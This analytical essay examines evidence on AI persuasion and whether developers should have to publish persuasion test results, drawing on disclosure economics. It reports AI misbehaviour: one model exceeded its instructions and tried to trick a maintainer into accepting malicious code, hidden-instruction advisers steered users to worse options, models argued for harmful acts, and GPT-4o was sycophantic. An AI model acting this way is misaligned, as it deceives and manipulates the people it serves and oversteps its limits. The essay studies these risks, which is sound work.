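Campaigns and fraudsters usually want people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

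The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but produced the fewest signatures. This may be because the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

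A modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, because there were only fifteen combinations and eight strategies. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation for the opinion scores to predict. Even so, a model with a low score for changing opinions may still be good at getting people to act.

### Outside the laboratory

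Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion. One group used the chatbot that covertly argued against their view, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

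The open conversation worked about as well as expected from the laboratory studies. The covert arguments may have failed because people resisted them, or because the policy seldom came up. The second possibility is less reassuring, since a company that controlled a popular chatbot could make it raise the subject more often.

Kalla's comparison also leaves out any influence an unmodified chatbot has, because the control group was using one. Such a chatbot may have some influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that a chatbot with no instruction to take a side still moved opinions by about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

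Tadepalli thinks laboratory effects are hard to find in the world because experiments supply the attention that real persuaders have to win. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply, and every one of them moves by 13 points, as in the laboratory. The average shift across everyone it texted is then:

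0.017 × 13 = 0.22 points

The real figure would probably be lower, because only 10% to 20% of those who replied to the campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more. The need to reach people also limits how much AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. But advertisements made with AI are different from conversations with it, and nobody could separate an effect of 0.22 points from everything else that influences an election. He also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their views very strongly. That is probably true of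 some of them, though Hackenburg's models won over nearly half of those who started out opposed.

Political opinions may be unusually hard to change without people noticing. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, even though they raised preferences for worse options by as much as 38 percentage points in the scenarios about money and 20 in those about feelings.

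The participants had no settled opinion to defend in these invented scenarios, but neither do many people who ask a chatbot which insurance to buy. So this experiment is probably a better guide to commercial advice than Kalla's, although it was much smaller and the participants' choices cost them nothing.

Attention is also less of an obstacle when the target is one particular person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that exceeded its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering. Maintainers read messages from strangers as part of their work, so the model did not need to reach thousands of people who would mostly ignore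 it.

Chat logs could show how often such things happen in ordinary use, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what the chatbot caused. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that the companies that run the chatbots also own much of this data.

### Two percentiles for GPT-4o

Linch compared two results for GPT-4o on arguments from ChangeMyView. The model scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test and at the 98th in a covert experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. The gap may reflect differences between the tests more than the model's persuasiveness.

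The Zurich researchers ran 34 accounts on the live forum for four months and posted more than 1,500 comments without telling users that an AI had written them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of those comments, says the system inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored its replies accordingly. Some accounts claimed professional authority or personal trauma. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the AI's comments were better than human ones at changing minds.

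OpenAI's evaluators graded arguments, whereas on the live forum the people who had posted the opinions decided whether a reply had changed their minds. OpenAI also compared the AI's replies with human replies it had picked as persuasive, while the Zurich percentile ranks the AI among the forum's users. That rank can be high simply because most users fail to change anyone's mind. If 95 out of 100 users have never done so, an account that does it once is above the 95th percentile.

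Neither figure is a correction of the other. The Zurich result is more relevant to concerns about deceptive accounts on social media, while OpenAI's is closer to a test of written argument. A developer could truthfully publish either number, but readers who saw only "78th percentile" would have a very different idea of the model from readers who saw only "98th percentile".

### Do automated tests agree?

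Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, so researchers and developers often use another AI as the target. For *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it argued for a false claim or rewrote a text to make it more convincing. The nine also included OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

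The tests score models in different units, so the researchers compared the order in which each test ranked them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, D, A, E, C. The differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

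The real tests agreed even less, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight that gave reliable results. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Random error probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, because each of the eight reliable tests ranked the models consistently across two halves of its questions.

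Most of the agreement between the tests came from weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but 0.00 among the five most advanced. Five models are too few to settle the question, but regulators care most about the strongest models, and these tests did not consistently identify which of those was the most persuasive.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, which the researchers scored as zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced its target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Its low overall score on that test therefore reflected unwillingness to mislead people rather than inability. Leaving out refused and empty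 attempts raised the average correlation between the tests only to 0.34, so refusals leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

The researchers also checked whether the tests were only measuring a model's general capability. They scored capability by averaging each model's results on two benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. A test of arguing for subjective opinions ranked the models much as this score did, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.58 for MakeMeSay and −0.04 for MakeMePay. It was −0.57 for the false-claim test, because the more capable models declined more often. Once the researchers removed the influence of general capability, the average agreement between the tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

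The public would therefore learn little from a developer's published score on the subjective-opinion test that it couldn't learn from ordinary benchmarks. MakeMePay measures something else, but it isn't clear that this is persuasiveness. These results come from tests on AI targets, so they don't cast the same doubt on experiments with people.

### Which numbers are worth reporting?

Randomised experiments can measure how far people's opinions shift, on average, just after a conversation with an AI, and this measure is reliable enough to report. Different teams have repeatedly found shifts of several points or more, and the differences between their results mostly make sense. In Hackenburg's experiment, AI models moved opinions on British policies by about 13 points. In an American experiment before the 2024 election, which PsyPost describes, a chatbot moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala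 Harris by only about 4 points, as one would expect when people have already picked a side.

Any such number needs a margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the restricted AI with the coached debaters using more than 1,000 conversations on each side, and the result was still uncertain by about 1.7 points in either direction. Halving that margin would take four times as many conversations. With only 200 on each side, the margin would be about 4 points, so a company could not tell a model that shifts opinions by 10 points from one that shifts them by 12.

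Developers should report effects on behaviour separately, since opinion scores may not predict them. The solid results so far are for small acts, such as signing a petition or giving away part of £1, and don't show that a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings. Developers could also report how often a model refuses to persuade and how many of its claims are false. Both are fairly easy to count, and a low persuasion score is hard to interpret without them.

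Percentiles are much less useful unless the developer explains who the AI was compared with and what counted as success. Rankings of advanced models by automated tests are even less useful, although a developer could use one to check whether an update had changed its own model. Nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of how many votes a model will change or how much money it will help someone steal, because both depend heavily on who uses the model and who listens.

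## What do developers know that outsiders cannot find out?

Outsiders can measure most of what matters about a chatbot that is already on sale, often for a few thousand dollars. They are much less likely to learn how persuasive an unreleased version is, what a company rewarded in training, or what happens when millions of people use the product. Developers may not know the answers to some important questions either, in which case a law that only required them to publish what they know would achieve little.

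| What the developer may know | Could an outsider with ordinary paid access find it out? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive a released model is | Yes, though usually some time after release | About $7,500 for a basic experiment on people |
| How persuasive a model is before release or without its refusals | Only with the developer's help, though partial substitutes exist | Over $100,000 for one substitute |
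| What post-training rewarded | No | Not for sale |
| How real users respond | Only in small groups of volunteers | Months of work with thousands of people |

### Testing a model that is on sale

A critic of disclosure laws could say that developers have no information advantage to correct, because anyone can buy access to a chatbot and test how persuasive it is. Governments already pay people to do this. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, for example, describes the institute's part in Hackenburg's earlier study of 19 models.

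The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues built to count persuasion attempts, supports the critic's view. It covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes. GPT-4o served as both the simulated user and the judge, and its verdicts agreed with those of human raters 84% of the time. Many of the models argued for harmful acts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join ISIS. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

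Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic what they had found. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion, and its rate fell by about 50 percentage points on topics involving physical violence. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on the most harmful topics. None of this required a disclosure law. A full run of the tests took about ten minutes and some 7,200 calls to AI models, which would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The developers may even have known less than the outsiders. Kowal, Timm and colleagues write in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that tests of whether models refuse to incite or radicalise people had been "largely overlooked".

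Kowal and colleagues credit their research with part of Gemini's improvement, but only Google knows how much the model would have changed anyway. Google also replaced the available version of Gemini twice during the project and withdrew earlier ones. Outsiders may therefore be unable to test whether this year's model is more persuasive than last year's, while the developer can keep every version for comparison.

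The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures willingness, and finding out whether a model succeeds takes human participants. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a study of how people responded to GPT-5's arguments, participants in text conversations earned a median of $16.18 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 conversations, typically 14 minutes long, to compare two persuaders with a margin of error below 2 points. At the GPT-5 study's rate, that many would cost:

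2,000 × 14/60 × $16.18 ≈ $7,550

Staff, software and recruitment fees would add to the cost. A comparison with experts costs more, since Hackenburg's canvassers earned £140 an hour. But a university or a newspaper could afford the basic experiment.

The bigger problem is that outsiders' experiments usually come too late to warn people before a model reaches them. Data collection for the GPT-5 study ran from January to May 2026, months after the model's release. Linch points out that until June 2026 the published experiments had covered only models from 2024 and 2025.

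### Versions that outsiders cannot buy

A public model may refuse to mislead people even though it is very good at it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was very good at misleading people when it did argue for a false claim. A developer can avoid the refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which will follow almost any instruction, but customers can't buy one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast customers can send requests may also leave outsiders with too little data for a reliable result.

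The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, records that Anthropic and Meta used helpful-only versions in tests related to biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI used a version with reduced refusals in its cybersecurity tests. These companies could do the same for persuasion, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. But outsiders often can't tell how hard a company tried to elicit a model's abilities. The institute compared eight developers in late 2025, and five reported no elicitation methods for their main models.

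Government institutes can find out some of this, because developers sometimes give them early access. But Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is plenty of time for an automated test like the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It might be enough for an experiment on thousands of people if the institute had everything ready, but it is too short to study whether the effects last. The developer also decides whether to invite the institute, and a non-disclosure agreement might prevent the institute from telling the public what it found.

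Outsiders with enough money can build a substitute for some of this. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. They could then use it to choose replies from models they couldn't retrain. The researchers had collected the conversations in their own experiments, but buying that many would cost about $140,000 at $2.50 each, the GPT-5 study's price for a text conversation of about nine minutes. The method makes a model more persuasive by selecting among its possible replies, so it doesn't help when all of them are refusals.

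### Training and everyday use

It is even harder for outsiders to find out what a company rewarded in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the process. The model writes replies, the company scores them using several signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If one of those signals is the user's approval, the model may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Outsiders can observe the result but can only guess at the cause, and knowing the cause would help them predict how the next version will behave.

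Companies publish little that would help outsiders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It also found that outsiders struggle to check whether a safeguard works when the company has not explained which risk it is for.

Companies also run A/B tests on their users, giving some of them a new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used ChatGPT, and that by April 2025 the rate at which they returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. A company could use a similar test to measure whether a new version changes people's minds, for example by asking some users the same question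 before and after a month of using it. Outsiders would have no way of knowing that the company had done this.

An outsider can recruit volunteers instead, as Kalla did when he had 3,160 people use a chatbot for eight weeks. This works for common effects but not for rare ones. In 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. In a group the size of Kalla's, the same rate would give:

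3,160 × 0.0007 ≈ 2 people

Two people are too few to show whether a new version has made matters worse. OpenAI's figure is about mental health, but the same problem would arise with any rare effect of persuasion, such as a chatbot that talks one user in ten thousand out of his savings. The company might find the pattern in its logs, but outsiders can't buy those, and users would have good reason to object if outsiders could.

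### What OpenAI knew in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company's account and the New York Times investigation, for which the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, largely agree about what OpenAI knew before the release:

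- The new version generally did well on the company's standard automated tests.
- Users in an A/B test liked it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back daily.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and discussed the problem in a Slack channel.
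- The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training.
- None of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI decided to launch the new version because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It did not proactively announce the update, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed. So a user who opened ChatGPT that weekend could not have known that some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the new version.

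But OpenAI didn't know how sycophantic the model was, because it hadn't measured its sycophancy. It identified the likely role of the thumbs-up ratings only afterwards. Users complained almost at once, and by Monday the company was restoring the previous version. So the critic is right that the public can quickly notice how a released model behaves, at least when the behaviour is this obvious. The testers' doubts would have been most useful a few days earlier, when only OpenAI knew about them.

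A duty to publish test results might not have helped. OpenAI could have complied by publishing good scores and a successful A/B test, which would have made the update look safe. The warning came from employees' impressions, which a law about test results would probably not cover. A persuasion score might not have revealed the problem either, because a model that agrees with everyone may be bad at changing minds but can still make people more certain of their false beliefs.

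### When nobody has measured

In an article published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Linch gives one of the bleaker assessments of what anyone knows about AI persuasion. He thinks that people understand it "substantially worse" than they understand AI's abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. His best guess is that AI persuades somewhat better than an average person but no better than an average professional. AI has beaten experts in experiments, but he gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. Someone who weighed the same evidence differently could easily disagree.

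Linch's judgement is good evidence about public knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what developers know, because he can't see their unpublished results either.

OpenAI, at least, does not seem to have looked very hard. Before it began a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, it had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In spring 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. A year later the company still called its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. Google has done more, as its nine studies with human participants show.

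When a company says nothing about a risk, outsiders can't easily tell whether it studied the risk and kept the results private or never looked. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, looked at 18 information-sector companies in the top 100. Only 44% of them acknowledged the risk of false information, even though experts rated the sector's vulnerability to it as extreme.

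These possibilities call for different laws: a duty to publish if the company has results, and a duty to test if it has none. A duty to test would also need a duty to report, since otherwise the company would learn how persuasive its models are and outsiders would not.

In Akerlof's used-car market, it did little harm when buyers and sellers were equally ignorant. Equal ignorance is more harmful here, because a chatbot can talk someone into a bad decision even if its developer hasn't measured how persuasive it is. The developer is also much better placed to find out. It has the helpful-only versions and the usage data, and a basic experiment is so cheap that expense is a poor excuse for not running one.

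### How companies shape what is known

Companies can also benefit from not knowing about risks. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices that obscure risks. A company can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk.

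OpenAI's missing sycophancy test is an example of developers' influence over research. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one as well. OpenAI was already working on one, and nothing suggests that it avoided the test on purpose, but this did not help users. Its release notes gave little detail, which limited what outsiders could see. OpenAI also did not acknowledge that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations until after the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company in August 2025. The timing looks bad, but it does not show when the company first knew.

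The Tobacco Institute, the American tobacco industry's lobby group, ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" that trained employees and allies to give the public messages favourable to cigarettes. *INDRA* (2026), a paper about a tool for exploring industry archives, describes a search for the college's name that returns 2,936 documents. The outsiders linked to the college included lawyers, farming organisations and executives from Eastman Kodak, which made material for cigarette filters. A farmer repeating the industry's arguments probably sounded more independent than a cigarette company would have.

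Litigation eventually revealed the tobacco industry's internal information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts how the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The report uses this history to argue that AI companies should be transparent about their internal research, because they have the fullest information about their models.

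The similarity to tobacco companies is limited, because they had evidence that their product was killing people, and no one has shown that an AI developer is hiding a comparable finding about persuasion. OpenAI also published a fairly detailed account of its mistake within about a week of the release. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that companies can distort what the public understands even when the evidence is available. An AI company could do this with a persuasion score by publishing whichever percentile made its model look safest. Requiring companies to publish the score would then achieve little unless outsiders could check how they had arrived at it.

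## Would developers publish without a law, and would a law stop them testing?

Some economic theory suggests that developers would publish their results without a law, because customers would assume the worst about any that didn't. The theory doesn't hold when customers can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has tested its model, which is often true of persuasion. In that situation, a law that only required developers to publish existing results might lead some to stop testing, so lawmakers who want results would probably have to require the tests too.

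### How silence can give a seller away

Suppose five developers sell chatbots to hospitals, which don't want anyone manipulating their patients. Each developer has tested its chatbot and has a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. The hospitals know that every developer has a score, and they pay $1 a patient for each point of safety they expect. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but it can't lie about it.

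If all five keep quiet, the hospitals expect the average score of 3 and pay everyone $3. The developer with a 5 can get $5 by publishing, so it publishes. The hospitals then know that nobody who is still silent has a 5, and they pay the others less. That gives the next developer a reason to publish, and so on down the line:

| Scores of the silent developers | What hospitals pay a silent developer | Who gains by publishing next |
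|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $3.00 | The developer with a 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $2.50 | The developer with a 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | $2.00 | The developer with a 3 |
| 1, 2 | $1.50 | The developer with a 2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. The developer with a 1 may as well stay silent, because the hospitals can work out its score either way. Unravelling happens here because the developers with the best scores can prove them. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of good cars could not prove that their cars were good, so they withdrew them from sale.

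Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that unravelling doesn't need competition. His example is a lone seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything left out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

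Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary if disclosure is free. He thought a broad duty could do harm, because buyers would sue after any bad event and sellers would protect themselves by disclosing so much that the useful facts got lost. But he told readers to view this conclusion with "extreme caution", since his result fails when disclosure is costly. He also accepted that a duty seems to help when buyers don't know what to ask. A hospital's purchasing department could ask for a persuasion score, but a patient probably doesn't know they exist.

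Buyers must also be able to check what a seller tells them. A persuasion score is harder to check than the number of apples in a box, but easier than a promise that a product will make someone happy. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on a released chatbot, but their result may differ because they used other prompts or another control group. Grossman showed that when quality is hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty instead, such as a promise to pay if a car breaks down. That works only if both sides can see afterwards whether the car broke down. A patient who buys a useless supplement after talking to a chatbot can seldom show that the conversation caused the purchase, so it would be difficult to write a warranty against manipulation.

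Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A developer might have results from nine persuasion tests and know that most readers will look at only two. Sceptical readers would assume that the other seven results were no better than the two they saw, but they wouldn't know how much worse. The missing seven could matter a lot, because different automated tests rank the same models very differently.

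### When silence may mean "not tested"

The hospitals in the example knew that all five developers had a score. Real customers often can't know whether a developer has one, as with OpenAI's models since the company dropped its persuasion ratings.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined a similar puzzle about why company managers often withhold earnings forecasts even when releasing them would not affect the company's future earnings. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) summarises Dye's answer, which is that a silent manager may have no information, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no information. DeMarzo and colleagues give the example of a PhD student seeking an academic job who doesn't mention having a paper under review. A journal may have rejected the paper, or the student may never have submitted one.

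The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose there are now many developers, whose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and hospitals pay a price equal to the safety they expect. A share q of developers have tested their chatbots. The hospitals know q but not which developers have tested, and a developer that hasn't tested can't prove that it hasn't. Let t be the price paid to a developer that publishes no score. A tested developer publishes its score if it is above t and hides it if it is below.

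1. Untested developers are a share 1 − q of the total, and their average safety is 1/2.
2. Tested developers that hide their scores are a share qt of the total, because a fraction t of evenly spread scores are below t. Their average safety is t/2.
3. The price t has to equal the average safety of all the silent developers:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

4. Multiply both sides by the bottom of the fraction, double everything and collect the terms:

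qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

5. The positive solution of this quadratic equation is:

t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q

If half the developers have tested, q is 0.5 and t is (0.707 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have not tested, 207 have tested and hide the result, and 293 publish. The 707 that don't publish have an average safety of (500 × 0.5 + 207 × 0.207)/707, which is also about 0.41, so the hospitals pay the right price on average. But they can't tell a developer that hid a score of 0.05 from one that never tested and would have scored 0.95.

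Hiding gets harder as more developers test, but only slowly. When 90% of developers have tested, t is 0.24, and when 99% have, it is 0.09. Because scores are evenly spread, t is also the fraction of tested developers that hide their scores, so at 99% about one in eleven still does. Unravelling is complete only when every developer has tested and the hospitals know this.

All this assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence, and experiments suggest that many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, accurately predicted what receivers would do.

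Suppose the hospitals are this trusting and always pay a silent developer the overall average of $3. The developers with scores of 4 and 5 still publish, but those with 1 and 2 stay silent and get more than their chatbots are worth. A buyer of apples would soon notice the mistake by opening a few boxes. Buyers get much worse feedback about persuasion, since most participants in the experiment with secretly biased AI advisers still called them helpful. A large hospital might learn from patients' complaints, but an individual user probably wouldn't find out.

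### How a duty to publish could stop testing

The obvious remedy is to make developers publish whatever test results they have. The main economic objection is that this would affect whether they test at all. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, analysed testing and disclosure when a test costs nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost vary between firms and showed that firms test more when they don't have to disclose the results.

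The same example shows how. Take a developer deciding whether to test when half the others have tested and the law lets everyone keep quiet. If it tests, there is a 41.4% chance that it will score below the threshold, hide the result and get 0.414. There is a 58.6% chance that it will score above the threshold, and those scores average 0.707. Its expected price is:

0.414 × 0.414 + 0.586 × 0.707 ≈ 0.586

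A developer gets 0.414 without a test, so the test is worth about 0.17. If half the developers can test for less than that, half of them will, as assumed in the example.

Now suppose a law makes every developer that tests publish its score. The hospitals know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay it the overall average of 0.5. A developer that tests is paid its true score, which may be anything from 0 to 1 but also averages 0.5.

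| Rule | Average price with a test | Price without a test | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers may keep quiet | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.172 |
| Developers must publish any result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Half of the lost incentive to test comes from the fact that a developer that tests can no longer hide a bad score, and half from the fact that one that doesn't test is no longer suspected of hiding one. Any cost is now enough to put a developer off testing. The share of developers publishing a score falls from 29% before the law to zero, whereas lawmakers might have expected it to rise to 50%, the share that had tested.

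A milder law that required developers to disclose only whether they had tested, not their score, could have the same effect. The hospitals would then know which developers were withholding a score, and unravelling would force those developers to publish it. DeMarzo and colleagues make the general point that if buyers can see whether a seller took a test, the seller gains nothing on average by taking it, and so won't pay for it.

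A value of exactly zero depends on some strong assumptions:

- Before it tests, the developer knows no more about its chatbot than the hospitals do.
- The developer cares only about its average price and doesn't mind risk. A cautious developer would pay to avoid the test.
- The hospitals know how many developers have tested, and draw the right conclusions from silence.
- The results don't help the developer improve its chatbot, or decide how to price or use it.
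- Nobody breaks the law by testing and pretending not to have.

Some testing returns if the first assumption is relaxed. A developer that expects a good result will test even if it has to publish, and the hospitals will then think worse of those that don't test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020) studies sellers who already know more than buyers before investigating. In that case, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome, and under certain conditions voluntary disclosure does better.

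Testing also keeps some value if the developer can adjust its price to the result. Polinsky and Shavell prove this in general, and a small example shows why. Suppose a chatbot costs nothing to run and is equally likely to be harmless or to do $4 of harm to every customer. The number of customers, in thousands, is 10 minus the price minus the harm they expect. Without a test, customers expect $2 of harm, so the developer does best by charging $4 and earns $16,000 from 4,000 customers. With a test and a duty to publish, it charges $5 and earns $25,000 if the chatbot is harmless, or charges $3 and earns $9,000 if it isn't. The average is $17,000, so the test is worth $1,000 to the developer.

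But Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, with demand of this kind, a test is worth twice as much to society as to the firm. A test that cost $1,500 would be worth running for society, but the developer wouldn't run it. Letting firms hide bad results is a crude way to make up the difference. Firms run more tests and so publish more good results, but some customers keep buying products that the firm knows are harmful. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better overall, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

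Less testing isn't always a loss. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. In the hospital example, the average price across all developers is 0.5 under either rule. Testing only moves money from untested developers to tested ones, so the cost of the tests is wasted unless they lead somebody to make a better decision. Persuasion tests probably could. For example, a hospital that learned that a chatbot was good at selling things could forbid it to recommend products, or buy another one.

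Economists also disagree about whether tougher penalties lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who has to pay damages for hiding an estimate of what an asset is worth. The seller disclosed less often when either the damages or the chance of getting caught rose, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, analyzed disputes between shareholders and managers and found instead that greater liability encouraged disclosure. A large fine may therefore not make AI developers disclose more.

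### Do developers have other reasons to test?

The objection is less worrying if developers test for reasons that have little to do with what customers will pay, which seems to be true today. If a perfectly safe chatbot earned $100 million, a gain of 0.17 would be worth $17 million, while participants for a basic experiment on persuasion cost about $7,550. With a reward that large, nearly every developer would test, and those with good results would advertise them. But very few developers advertise that their models are bad at persuading people, probably because few customers pay more for such a model. A law would therefore have little reward to remove.

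Google's safety framework commits it to assessing models for manipulation before their first outside release, so it needs the results for its own decisions. Companies also test new versions on users to see which one they like and return to. A duty to publish would not remove either reason to test. In the terms of the example, it would stop only those developers that need the chance of good publicity to make testing worth its cost.

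A duty to publish could still discourage some research. A developer that now runs an experiment out of curiosity can keep an alarming result private while it decides what to do. If it had to publish, the same result could lead to bad headlines, a lawsuit or questions from a regulator. Developers would probably keep running the routine checks before a release, but their lawyers might advise against optional studies, such as one on whether lonely users are easier to persuade. That would be a loss, because large exploratory studies such as Google's nine experiments have been more informative than the routine checks.

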